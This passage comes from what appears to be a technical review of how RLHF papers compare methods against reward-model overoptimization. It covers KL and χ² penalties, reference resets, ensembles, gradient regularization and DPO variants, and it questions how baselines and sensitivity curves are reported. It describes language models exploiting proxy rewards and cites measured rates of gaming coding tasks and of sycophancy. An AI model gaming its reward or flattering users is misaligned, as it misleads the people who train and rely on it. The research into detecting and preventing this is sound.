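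| Preference pairs | 116,000 | 580,000 | 1.2 million | 2.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 63.3% | 55.3% | 64.1% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 68.0% | 77.9% | 56.1% |
| Lead, in points | 39.0 | 4.7 | 22.7 | −8.0 |

Five times as much data raised the baseline by 42 points, slightly more than SignCert-PO did. SignCert-PO's lead doesn't shrink steadily, though, and apart from the first column these results are from single seeds, so differences of several points may be noise. With 2.3 million pairs, Dr.GRPO beat SignCert-PO at all six settings. This seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that SignCert-PO does no harm when the reward model is already reliable, although the reward model had begun to overfit by that point.

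For Qwen2.5 1.5B, Dr.GRPO rose from 66.9% to 94.5% with 580,000 pairs, and SignCert-PO reached 95.9%. The better reward model left little overoptimization for SignCert-PO to correct, so its lead was only 1.4 points.

Within the Pythia family, the lead was also smaller for larger language models. It was 8.4 points at 2.8 billion parameters and 1.7 at 6.9 billion, though the second figure comes from one seed. This could mean that larger models need the mitigation less. But the gold model also changed between the 1-billion-parameter model and the larger ones, so size may not be the only reason.

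### Why did the ensemble do so badly?

In the newer experiments, the ensemble did worse than Dr.GRPO in all four TL;DR setups. With Pythia 1B, it ended well below the starting model. One of its summaries degenerated into repetitions of the word "help". A penalty on disagreement can't prevent this if all the reward models score such summaries highly.

Coste and colleagues had found that a conservative ensemble matched or beat a single reward model at every β. Several differences could explain the conflict. The newer ensemble had three members instead of five, and Coste and colleagues had seen a noticeable gap between three members and four. It also subtracted a multiple of the scores' standard deviation instead of their variance. The training algorithm and task also differed. Member size is a less likely cause, because replacing the small reward models with full-sized ones left the win rate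 at 5.9%.

The paper lists no separate search over β or the disagreement penalty for the ensemble, so the 6.1% figure may reflect the settings more than the ensemble method. The ensemble is a baseline in this study, and its result deserves the same suspicion as that of the KL-penalty baseline in a paper about ensembles. The lead that Coste and colleagues found doesn't automatically carry over to a new setup.

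### Resets against a tuned β

Ackermann and colleagues make the strongest claim about the KL coefficient, β. They state in a caption that reference resets, which periodically move the reference point of the KL penalty to the current model, outperform all possible values of β.

The theoretical result that resets should only weaken the penalty comes from a short calculation. For a proxy reward *r*, the ideal result of training with a KL penalty is a model that multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If the reference point moves to this model and training starts again, each answer picks up the same factor a second time. After *k* rounds the total factor is

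$$\left(e^{r/\beta}\right)^k = e^{r/(\beta/k)},$$

which is what a single round with a coefficient of β/*k* would give. Five rounds with β at 0.3 should therefore end in the same place as one long round with β at 0.06.

Ackermann and colleagues compared these two settings on TL;DR with Pythia 1B. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were indeed similar, but gold reward was much higher with resets. The theory describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and doesn't predict which of the many models with a similar proxy reward training actually finds.

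They attribute the improvement to resets moving the language model into flatter regions, where small changes to its parameters barely change the proxy reward. They argue that the reward model is more accurate there because sharp peaks in proxy reward are often errors. In a run with resets, gradient size, sharpness and the reward model's error all fell together once proxy reward had levelled off. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that flatness caused the improvement.

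The table gives the win rates on TL;DR, with the same gold model as in the smaller SignCert-PO experiments.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets lead by 8 to 16 points in three setups and trail by half a point in the fourth. Since Ackermann and colleagues tuned β for the fixed reference, their lead of 16 points is harder to dismiss than SignCert-PO's lead of 39. But their claim about "all possible" values of β goes beyond the evidence, since their listed search for Pythia 1B covered six values from 0.03 to 0.08. The narrow, evenly spaced range suggests that they already knew roughly where the best value was, so the claim may well be true for a constant β in this setup.

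Ackermann and colleagues also tested a β that changes during training. They kept the reference fixed and divided β by the number of the current round, which in theory matches the effect of resets round by round. This schedule clearly improved on a constant β but still did worse than resets. The lead of resets over the best KL penalty they tried is therefore smaller than the 16-point lead over a constant β.

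Ackermann and colleagues' sweep covers the baseline but shows little of how the mitigation depends on β, which is the opposite of the gap in SignCert-PO's sweep. They searched β from 0.2 to 0.4 for resets, and the win rates report only the best result. A β borrowed from a project without resets could be off by a factor of five, and no curve shows how much that would reduce performance. Resets also need many more training steps. Performance generally improved with more steps between resets, but they settled on 200 because 400 took too much compute.

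### Removing β altogether

Ackermann and colleagues then target flatness directly with gradient regularization, which penalises large gradients and needs no KL penalty. The method computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small distance along it, and computes the gradient again. It uses the difference between the two gradients to change the parameters so that the gradient shrinks.

On AlpacaFarm, where every method had early stopping, gradient regularization won 18.5% of comparisons with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, while a tuned KL penalty won 16.9%. With the 3-billion-parameter version, the win rates were 59.2% and 52.8%. The listed search at that size covered one strength of gradient regularization and two values of the KL coefficient β, so extra tuning of gradient regularization can't explain its 6.4-point lead.

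For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the entire pipeline was repeated three times, including the search for settings. The KL penalty's win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%, depending on the starting model and the reward model. Gradient regularization still beat it every time, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. The spread between repetitions is several times larger than these leads, which is why it helps to compare methods within each repetition.

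Resets did less well here than on TL;DR, where they had large leads. They trailed the KL penalty in two of the three repetitions and led by 3.9 points in the one with the most accurate reward model. They were half a point ahead at 0.5 billion parameters and 3.6 points behind at 3 billion. The baseline also had early stopping this time, but the task and the gold model changed too, so early stopping may not fully explain the difference.

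A method that drops β still needs a sensitivity curve, because the strength of the gradient penalty has to be tuned instead. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues tried four strengths, each about three times the last, and got win rates of 48.7%, 58.4%, 55.5% and 47.6%. These are single runs from a test of design choices, and they may differ in length from the main experiments. Even so, the best of them is below the 62.2% that a tuned KL penalty reached on the same task and model, so the gradient penalty's lead on AlpacaFarm may not be general.

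### Two baselines for the same model

The KL-penalty baseline for Pythia 1B on TL;DR wins 62.2% of comparisons in one of the 2026 papers and 21.0% in the other. The 41-point difference is larger than the lead of either paper's mitigation.

One would expect the two results to be close. Three researchers, including Ackermann, co-wrote both papers. Both use the same gold model and eight answers per prompt, and both train with Dr.GRPO, although one calls it GRPO in its results. The starting models won 17.8% and 15.7%. The differences arise later:

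| | Ackermann and colleagues | SignCert-PO experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline win rate | 62.2% | 21.0% |
| Preference pairs | 278,496 | 116,000 |
| Values of β searched | 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 | 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Training steps | Not stated for this result | 2,000 |
| Checkpoint | Not stated for this result | Last |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 |

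The amount of preference data could account for most of the difference. In the SignCert-PO experiments, increasing the data from 116,000 to 580,000 pairs raised the baseline's final win rate to 63.3%, with the same number of steps and a new search for β. Ackermann and colleagues used an amount between the two.

The choice of checkpoint could also account for most of the gap. With only 116,000 pairs, the baseline in the SignCert-PO paper reached 55.8% before it declined, which is within 7 points of the other paper's result. Ackermann and colleagues mention early stopping for AlpacaFarm but don't say which checkpoint their TL;DR results come from. A reward model trained on more data is harder to exploit, which makes the choice of checkpoint matter less, so the effects of the two explanations overlap and can't simply be added.

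The SignCert-PO search jumps from a β of 0.01 to 0.1, and all six values that Ackermann and colleagues tried lie between those two. The reward models differ, so the same β may not have the same effect in both papers. But the SignCert-PO search picked 0.01, and at that value the model went far past its peak. If the search ranked values by final win rate, 0.1 must have done no better than about 21%, possibly because it kept the model too close to its starting point. In that case, some β between too weak and too strong would probably let training settle near the peak. If the search instead ranked values by their best checkpoint, it wasn't selecting for the best final result. Either way, 21.0% probably understates what a tuned KL penalty can achieve with 116,000 pairs.

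The learning rate is an unlikely explanation. Ackermann and colleagues used the higher rate, which should make a model pass its peak sooner and make their baseline worse, unless they also trained for fewer steps. The effect of the sampling temperature is unclear.

These differences also rule out ranking the mitigations across papers. Resets reached 78.1% and SignCert-PO 60.0%, but the reward model used with resets was trained on more than twice as much data. SignCert-PO reached 77.9% with 1.2 million pairs.

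Directly testing the six missing β values, from 0.03 to 0.08, on the 116,000 pairs with one seed each would take about 25 hours on eight GPUs. One Dr.GRPO step with Pythia 1B took about 7.5 seconds on that hardware, so a run of 2,000 steps takes a little over four hours.

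## If the peaks tie, can a method still be better because it is easier to tune?

The invented ensemble tied with its baseline at the peak, but its performance fell less when β was too low. Two studies make a similar case for real methods. One replaced the KL penalty with a steeper penalty, and the other compared three ways of training directly on preference pairs.

### A steeper penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, kept the usual RLHF recipe but penalised the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead of the KL divergence. Both divergences depend on how much more likely an answer has become. Let ρ be the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. Averaging over the trained model's answers,

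$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}[\ln \rho], \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}[\rho - 1].$$

An answer that has become 10 times as likely counts for 2.3 in the KL average and 9 in the χ² average. One that has become 1,000 times as likely counts for 6.9 and 999.

Suppose the reward model overrates an answer that the starting model gives once in a million tries, and training raises its frequency to 10%. The KL divergence is then 1.06 nats and the χ² divergence is about 10,000. If training instead raises the share of concise answers from 10% to 80%, the KL divergence is 1.36 nats and the χ² divergence is 5.4. The KL penalty is therefore slightly larger for the harmless change in style than for the exploit, while the χ² penalty is more than 1,800 times larger for the exploit.

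Reward models tend to be least reliable on answers that the starting model rarely gives, because their training data contains few of them. A penalty that targets rare answers should therefore prevent much overoptimization while still letting the model change in ordinary ways. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound, in terms of the χ² divergence, on the improvement in true reward, and this bound suggests a value for the coefficient.

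### Gold reward at every coefficient

For their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used the 1.4-billion-parameter starting model and the training code from Coste and colleagues' work on ensembles. The proxy reward model was based on Pythia-70M, and the gold reward model had 8 billion parameters. They trained five seeds at each coefficient and reported the median gold reward with its standard deviation.

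At the best coefficient for each penalty, χ² reached 16.94 ± 0.07 and KL reached 16.81 ± 0.27. These peaks nearly tie, since the difference of 0.13 is about half the standard deviation of the KL result. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered its score to 9.16.

Laidlaw and colleagues also say that χ² tends to be more robust to the choice of coefficient. They tested both penalties at the same nine coefficients, and their appendix gives the gold reward at each one. Bold marks rewards above the starting model's 16.37.

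| Coefficient | χ² penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 ± 0.68 | 8.80 ± 2.24 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 ± 3.27 | 9.48 ± 1.02 |
| 0.0008 | **16.94 ± 0.07** | 8.84 ± 0.42 |
| 0.0025 | **16.84 ± 0.08** | 14.22 ± 2.81 |
| 0.008 | **16.71 ± 0.11** | 12.73 ± 2.75 |
| 0.025 | **16.59 ± 0.11** | **16.81 ± 0.27** |
| 0.08 | **16.43 ± 0.07** | **16.52 ± 0.08** |
| 0.25 | 16.22 ± 0.10 | 16.33 ± 0.04 |
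| 0.8 | 16.13 ± 0.10 | 16.25 ± 0.13 |

The χ² penalty improved on the starting model at five coefficients spanning a factor of 100, while the KL penalty did so at two, spanning a factor of about 3. By this measure, the claim holds in RLHF.

The rows make χ² look like protection against a weak penalty, since it leads at the five smallest coefficients and trails at the four largest. But a coefficient of 0.0008 doesn't mean the same thing for both penalties. χ² grows so much faster that the same number gives a stronger penalty. Lining up the curves at their peaks removes this shift. The next table shows how much gold reward each method loses when a user misses its best coefficient by a given factor:

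| | 10 times too small | 3 times too small | 3 times too large | 10 times too large | 30 times too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² penalty | 7.74 | 2.89 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| KL penalty | 2.59 | 4.08 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

All of the extra width is on the strong side, where the coefficient is too large. At ten times too large, χ² keeps 60% of its gain over the starting model, while KL ends up slightly worse than the starting model. When the coefficient is ten times too small, χ² does about as badly as no penalty at all. The KL results on the weak side vary too much between seeds for their order to mean much, but they give no reason to think χ² is safer there.

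The two penalty formulas help explain this. At their best coefficients, the penalties are equal for an answer that has become about 120 times as likely. The χ² penalty is smaller below that point, so it allows more ordinary changes, but above it the penalty is larger and quickly becomes large enough to prevent further increases. Strengthening it tenfold still allows some small changes, which may be why gold reward falls so slowly.

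### The claim outside RLHF

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested both penalties in four simulated environments with flawed proxy rewards: merging traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a grid on which a robot waters tomatoes. In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed. A policy trained on it parks a car on the on-ramp to keep the highway moving, and the true reward, which is based on commute times, collapses.

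They applied each penalty in more than one way. Ordinary RLHF penalises unusual actions, while their alternative penalises unusual combinations of situation and action. The difference matters when a small change in behaviour leads to very different situations later. In RLHF the model gives one answer to one prompt, so the two versions are equivalent.

The table shows the range of coefficients at which the alternative version beat the starting policy's true reward. An asterisk marks a range that extends to the largest coefficient tested.

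| Environment | χ² penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.00002 to 0.0002* (10-fold) | 0.0001 to 0.01* (100-fold, with one gap) |
| Pandemic | 0.0016 to 0.08* (50-fold, with one gap) | 0.012 to 1.2* (100-fold) |
| Insulin | 0.005 to 0.025 (5-fold) | 0.006 to 0.03 (5-fold) |
| Tomatoes | 0.0025 to 0.05* (20-fold) | 0.08 to 16* (200-fold) |
| RLHF | 0.0008 to 0.08 (100-fold) | 0.025 to 0.08 (3-fold) |

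χ² has the wider range only in RLHF. In three of the other environments, the range runs into the edge of the grid, and the KL grids extend further, so the true widths are unknown. Insulin is the only one of the four where both ranges end inside the grid, and there the widths are equal.

In the pandemic simulator, χ² beat the starting policy at 5 of 7 coefficients and KL at 7 of 14, so χ² looks easier to tune if we count successful settings, even though it works over a narrower range. Laidlaw and colleagues tried more KL values because theory gives less guidance on where to look, and many of the extra values were too weak to work.

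Outside RLHF, penalising situations as well as actions widens the range of coefficients that work. In insulin dosing, penalising both beat the starting policy at six of the 21 coefficients tested, while penalising actions alone never beat it. This benefit can't carry over to ordinary RLHF, because the two kinds of penalty are the same there. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

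### Three ways to train on preference pairs

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with \*PO*, set out to find which of three methods a practitioner with a small search budget should choose. These are preference optimization methods, like the direct alignment algorithms that Rafailov and colleagues tested, rather than mitigations as such:

- **DPO** compares how much more likely each answer has become since the start of training, and pushes the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one.
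- **LN-DPO**, which Ahrabian and colleagues introduced, does the same but divides by the answer's length, so that long answers don't dominate.
- **SimPO** also corrects for length, but it drops the comparison with the starting model and requires the preferred answer to lead by a set margin.

They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on one safety dataset and tested it on prompts from another. For each method they searched over the learning rate, the number of epochs and the method's own settings. The gold model was a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They ran the experiments on a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs.

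The three methods scored within 0.05 points of one another at their best settings, with DPO at about 1.6. SimPO's answers were 23% shorter than DPO's, an advantage that the gold reward doesn't show.

Ahrabian and colleagues then compared the methods at a weaker setting, the one that beats 75% of each method's own other settings. The figures are head-to-head win rates, scored by the gold model, and the remaining comparisons are ties.

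| | Best settings | 75th-percentile settings |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO against DPO | 51.1% to 47.5% | 54.3% to 44.3% |
| LN-DPO against DPO | 49.5% to 49.0% | 51.8% to 45.7% |
| SimPO against LN-DPO | 51.1% to 46.4% | 50.1% to 47.3% |

SimPO's lead over DPO grew from 3.6 points to 10.0, and LN-DPO's from 0.4 to 6.1. Ahrabian and colleagues call DPO's drop sharp and take it as evidence against comparing methods only at their best. They report both the near-tie at the peak and the larger differences away from it in the abstract of the published version, *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2025). They also found that a relatively large share of DPO's settings left the model worse than before training.

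However, a percentile depends on which settings the researchers included. The 2024 version adapted its ranges from earlier papers, and they differ a great deal. DPO's coefficient ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while LN-DPO's ran from 1.0 to 3.5 and SimPO's from 1.0 to 2.5.

LN-DPO's coefficient multiplies an average per token, while DPO's multiplies a sum over all tokens, so dividing LN-DPO's range by answer length puts both on one scale. For answers of 120 tokens, roughly the average length from the best DPO model, LN-DPO's range corresponds to about 0.008 to 0.03 on DPO's scale. Four of DPO's five values lie above that. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO scored higher with smaller coefficients, which means its search included several poor values that have no counterpart in LN-DPO's.

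Some of DPO's fragility is probably real. Its scores also varied more between runs at small coefficients, which are close to LN-DPO's range. But the study can't separate this fragility from the effect of the wider search. A DPO user who had read the study would also start at the recommended 0.05 and avoid most of the bad settings.

### What a wide range is worth

The RLHF table allows a rough estimate of the benefit to someone with a small budget. Suppose a user picks coefficients at random from the nine values and can tell which run came out best. These are the chances of finding at least one that improves on the starting model:

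| Coefficients tried | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² penalty | 56% | 83% | 95% |
| KL penalty | 22% | 42% | 58% |

Someone who tries all nine values will succeed with either penalty, so the benefit shrinks as the tuning budget grows. But few people would choose at random from a range that spans a factor of 10,000, and a user with some experience would do better with either method.

A wide range of good coefficients can also help someone who has found the best one. Laidlaw and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare the best models with the starting model. The median win rates over five seeds were close, at 52.8% for χ² and 51.5% for KL. But the χ² seeds ranged from 52.0% to 54.0%, while the KL seeds ranged from 11.9% to 53.8%. One of the five KL runs overoptimized badly at the coefficient with the highest median gold reward. Given that median and range, the average KL win rate can't have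 been higher than 44.5%, so training made the model worse on average.

This is the best evidence in either study that robustness matters. The KL curve drops by about 4 points below 0.025, and a setting that close to the drop leaves little room for an unlucky seed. The user did nothing wrong, and reporting the median peak would hide the failure. But one failed run out of five is a small sample. The gold rewards at that coefficient had a standard deviation of only 0.27, so the decline was apparently much milder when measured by the gold model than by GPT-4o mini.

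There are several reasons to be careful about counting width as a benefit.

A method's tuning range may look wide because of the units. A 10-fold range in a coefficient becomes 100-fold if the author reports the coefficient's square, even though every trained model stays the same.

This objection partly applies to the χ² result, because the two penalties grow at such different rates that multiplying both coefficients by the same factor doesn't change training by the same amount. It matters less to a user who has to guess the coefficient in the units the software provides.

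**A curve may be flat because the model learned little.** In Laidlaw and colleagues' results, a KL penalty on actions in the tomato environment had the widest range. It beat the starting policy at every coefficient from 0.008 to 16, a factor of 2,000. But it only raised the true reward from 5.86 to between 6.1 and 6.3, while the best χ² penalty reached 9.17. The RLHF result has a milder version of this problem, since a win rate of 52.8% against the starting model is a very small improvement. The wide range there mostly shows that χ² avoids damage. A comparison of widths should therefore also show how much each method gains.

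**A baseline with a good default doesn't need a wide range of working values.** If everyone knew that β = 0.02 worked, it wouldn't matter that 0.002 failed. RLHF doesn't seem to have such a default. The studies described so far settled on values from 0.005 to 0.1, which differ by a factor of 20, while the KL penalty worked here only within a factor of 3. Coste and colleagues got their best results at 0.01. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same starting model, and the nearest value they tested, 0.008, gave a gold reward of 12.73, far below the starting model's, though the gold model and some details of training differed. A team that trains repeatedly with similar data and reward scales may well have its own reliable default, and for that team the objection holds.

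**Tuning may require less retraining.** *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) shows how to adjust the strength of the KL penalty after training. The method uses the same formula as the calculation for reference resets. Squaring the factor exp(*r*/β) gives the model for half the β, and taking its square root gives the model for twice the β. The method approximates this during generation by blending the starting and trained models' predictions for each token. On a toy summarisation task with a known reward for length, the blended models closely matched retrained models.

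If this works in general, one training run can replace a sweep over β, and a narrow range of good β values is much less of a problem for the user. But the same formula wrongly predicted that resets would match a weaker penalty, so a blended model may also differ from a retrained one in gold reward. Blending also can't help a user who can't tell which strength is best.

### Do recent papers show the baseline's curve?

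Claiming that a method is robust means comparing it with a baseline, so the baseline needs a sensitivity curve too. Papers from 2025 and 2026 that make this claim often vary only their own method's settings.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) pits a model that looks for exploits, the Hacker, against an Auditor that tries to detect them. Its sensitivity table varies one setting at a time. Reducing the pressure on the Hacker from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the rate at which the model gamed coding tasks from 18.4% to 29.6%, and sycophancy from 36.4% to 43.0%. The paper notes that all the hacking measures stay far below the strongest baseline's. This comparison is useful, but it sets a range of results for the new method against a single result for the baseline.

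*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) varies five coefficients of its reward model and finds stable results except at extreme values. It measures how often the reward model picks the better of two answers on seven mathematics benchmarks, so the analysis doesn't show what happens to gold reward when a language model trains against the reward model. This matters because validation loss predicted overoptimization poorly for Coste and colleagues' reward models.

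*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to score unfamiliar answers cautiously, and tests it and an ordinary reward model with and without a KL penalty. The ordinary model did much better with the penalty, and the cautious one did better without it. This supports the claim that the cautious model doesn't need the penalty, but two settings per method show little about how performance varies with the penalty's weight, β.

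Ackermann and colleagues describe gradient regularization as robust to its settings, and they swept the learning rate for both their method and the KL penalty. They also acknowledge that the regularization strength needed tuning, as β did, and their summarisation test with four strengths supports this.

Fu and colleagues show the baseline's full trajectory beside that of their own method. But their default β was 0.005, and in separate runs with ordinary RLHF, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. A stronger penalty would probably have delayed the baseline's decline. Using the same β for both methods doesn't make the comparison fair, because the same β restrains the baseline less. Their sigmoid caps the reward at 1, whereas unshaped rewards can exceed 5.

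*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) comes closest to an even comparison, although it proposes an alternative to PPO rather than a mitigation. It varies the KL coefficient for both algorithms and finds very similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence, even though the other default settings came from earlier tuning of PPO. However, the reward comes from the reward model rather than a gold model. The plots of reward against KL divergence also don't show which coefficient produced each point, so readers can't tell which algorithm is easier to tune.

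## Can a sensitivity curve be reduced to one number?

Comparing four methods in six setups produces 24 sensitivity curves. Few readers will study them all, and when two curves cross, a plot doesn't show which method is better overall. One number per curve would fit in a table and give a ranking, but the ranking can depend on which number the author computes and over what range.

### Drawing the curve first

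A summary number is only as reliable as the sweep used to compute it. To sweep a single setting, Patterson and colleagues advise in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* choosing a range, then a rule for spacing the values within it, such as doubling each time, and running every value with enough seeds to estimate its average performance. Ten values with five seeds each already take 50 training runs.

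The shape of the curve shows whether the tested values were well chosen. A smooth hump with both slopes visible suggests a suitable range. A sharp spike suggests too few values near the peak, and the apparent sensitivity may come from the gaps between them. If the best result is at one end of the range, the range is too narrow and the true peak may lie outside it.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF sweep, the curve for the KL penalty is close to a spike. Gold reward rises from 12.73 at a coefficient of 0.008 to 16.81 at 0.025, the next value tested. The sharp change could be anywhere in that threefold gap, and the true peak could be higher than 16.81.

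Patterson and colleagues call a method insensitive if its worst result stays close to its best over a wide range of values. They add that this is hard to show because it requires testing many values across that range, possibly in several environments. Most RLHF sweeps fall well short of this, with three to nine values in one or two setups.

### Four summaries

Suppose a sweep covers *n* values of a setting, $s_1$ to $s_n$, with gold rewards $G_1$ to $G_n$. Let $G_0$ be the starting model's gold reward and $G^*$ the highest in the sweep.

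- **Mean:** $M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i G_i$. For evenly spaced values, the area under the curve is roughly this mean times the length of the range, so the two give the same ranking if every method has the same range.
- **Worst value:** $W = \min_i G_i$.
- **Width:** $w_p = s_{\text{hi}} / s_{\text{lo}}$, where $s_{\text{lo}}$ and $s_{\text{hi}}$ are the smallest and largest settings that keep at least a share *p* of the best gain, meaning $G \ge G_0 + p\,(G^* - G_0)$.
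- **Percentile:** $Q_q = G_{(k)}$ with $k = 1 + (n-1)q$, where $G_{(1)}$ is the lowest reward, $G_{(2)}$ the next lowest, and so on. A fractional *k* falls between two rewards. Setting *q* to 0.5 gives the median.

Here are all four for the invented ensemble and its baseline, first over the whole range of β and then without the two smallest values:

| | Baseline, 0.001 to 0.1 | Mitigation, 0.001 to 0.1 | Baseline, 0.01 to 0.1 | Mitigation, 0.01 to 0.1 |
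|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Worst value | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Width at half the gain | 3-fold | 30-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Over the whole range the mitigation wins on every measure. Over the shorter range it loses on three and ties on the fourth.

Suppose a user picks one of the tested settings at random. The mean is their average result, and they have an even chance of doing at least as well as the median. The width is closely related to their chance of picking an acceptable setting, and the worst value is the result they get if they are unlucky. All four numbers therefore depend on a guess about which settings people choose, and the author makes that guess by choosing the range.

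The result also depends on how the tested values are spaced. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the search for the baseline's β covered 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. A plain average over these six values gives the two strongest penalties a third of the weight, while the area under the curve on a linear axis gives them 73%. A logarithmic axis usually suits a coefficient better, since people think of β as "ten times too small" rather than "0.009 too small". It gives the two strongest penalties 35% of the weight, but it can't include β = 0.

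### Two curves with the same peak

The fitted formula for gold reward during training, *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*), allows an exact version of this test. Take one curve with *a* = 0.5219 and *b* = 0.2, and another with *a* = 0.3303 and *b* = 0.1. Both reach a gold reward of 1.00, the early curve at *d* = 5 and the late curve at *d* = 10. Integrating the formula from 0 to *D* and dividing by *D* gives the mean:

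$$M(D) = \frac{D}{2}\left(a + \frac{b}{2} - b \ln D\right).$$

| Range of *d* | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early curve | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Late curve | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The early curve has the higher mean until *D* reaches 11.2 (a KL divergence of about 125 nats), and the late curve has the higher mean after that. Either range can be reasonable, since a trainer with a moderate penalty may never reach 125 nats, while the nearly unpenalized runs of Wolf and colleagues went past 200.

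Changing the axis can also change which curve has the higher mean. Averaged over *d* from 0 to 10, the early curve leads by 0.81 to 0.75. When the same range is averaged over KL divergence, which is *d* squared, the late curve leads by 0.89 to 0.85, because squaring gives more weight to the later part of training. Without a penalty, *d* is roughly proportional to training steps, so if both methods drift at the same speed, averaging over steps and averaging over KL divergence could favor different methods in the same runs.

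The other summaries have problems of their own:

- **Median.** It flips as the mean does, from 0.85 against 0.60 over the shortest range to 0.48 against 0.87 over the longest. But the early curve's median over the longest range is twice its mean, since the median depends much less on how far gold reward falls in the collapse.
- **Worst value.** Both curves start at 0, so the two methods tie at 0 until the early curve falls below the starting model at *d* = 13.6. At *d* = 20 it has dropped to −1.55.
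- **Width.** The early curve stays within 10% of its peak from 2.9 to 7.4, and the late curve from 5.9 to 14.8. The late curve's stretch is twice as long, but both cover a factor of 2.5. This ratio is the same for every curve with this formula, so it can't rank anything.

### The same test on a real sweep

Laidlaw and colleagues' nine coefficients make a good test because they span a wide range at nearly equal ratios. The starting model scores 16.37.

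| Range of coefficients | 0.00008 to 0.8 | 0.0008 to 0.8 | 0.025 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, χ² | 15.46 | 16.55 | 16.34 |
| Mean, KL | 13.33 | 14.53 | 16.48 |
| Median, χ² | 16.43 | 16.59 | 16.33 |
| Median, KL | 14.22 | 16.25 | 16.43 |
| Worst value, χ² | 9.20 | 16.13 | 16.13 |
| Worst value, KL | 8.80 | 8.84 | 16.25 |

Over all nine coefficients, χ² has a clearly higher mean and median than the KL penalty, while their worst values are close. Without the two smallest coefficients, the worst value for χ² is more than 7 points higher. With only the four largest, the KL penalty is higher on all three measures, by 0.10 to 0.14 points. An author could therefore favor either method by choosing the range, and each range would look reasonable in a methods section.

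The width has a different problem, which is that it depends on the baseline it is measured from. Gao and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every reward model score changes nothing of substance, so the zero is arbitrary. If "within 90% of the peak" means 90% of the raw score, χ² has a width of 1,000-fold and KL has a width of 32-fold, and both ranges include settings that left the model worse than before training. If it means 90% of the gain over the starting model, only one setting qualifies for each penalty. At half the gain, χ² has a tenfold range and KL still has a single value. The definition above therefore uses the gain, but the share *p* remains a free choice.

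Using a width also means assuming that the good settings form one unbroken stretch, which theory doesn't guarantee. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four shapes that Khalaf and colleagues found possible for methods that optimize at inference time: steady improvement, rise and fall, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. A method with the last shape could have good settings at both ends and bad ones between them.

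Gaps also occur in practice. In the pandemic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² penalty on situations and actions beat the starting policy at settings from 0.0016 to 0.016, fell slightly short at 0.04, and beat it again at 0.08. The width is 10-fold if the range ends at the gap and 50-fold if it extends to 0.08. The shortfall at 0.04 was 0.08 points, less than the standard deviation over seeds, so a small amount of noise is enough to change the width by a factor of five.

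### Both ends of a full sweep are the same

The worst values over the full range are nearly tied because the methods behave alike at both extremes of the coefficient. Each method maximises proxy reward minus a coefficient times some measure of distance from the starting model. With the coefficient at zero, the method simply maximises proxy reward. As the coefficient grows without limit, the penalty for any change outweighs the gain in proxy reward, so the ideal result is the starting model itself. This holds for the KL penalty, χ² and any other distance that is zero only when the model hasn't changed.

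Two ideally optimized penalty methods therefore share both ends of their sensitivity curves. If the unpenalized model is the worst point on each curve, as expected when overoptimization is severe, both methods have the same worst value over the full range. That value depends on the reward model and the training run, not on the penalty.

Real training stops before reaching the ideal result, but the measured curves come close to this pattern. At the smallest coefficient, both penalties scored about the same as training with no penalty, and their scores differed from each other by much less than the KL result's standard deviation. At the largest coefficient, both scored slightly below the starting model.

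The worst value is useful only if the range excludes the shared collapse, and it then depends largely on where the author sets the cut-off. In the table above, moving the lower limit by a factor of ten raises the worst value for χ² from 9.20 to 16.13 but barely changes the one for KL.

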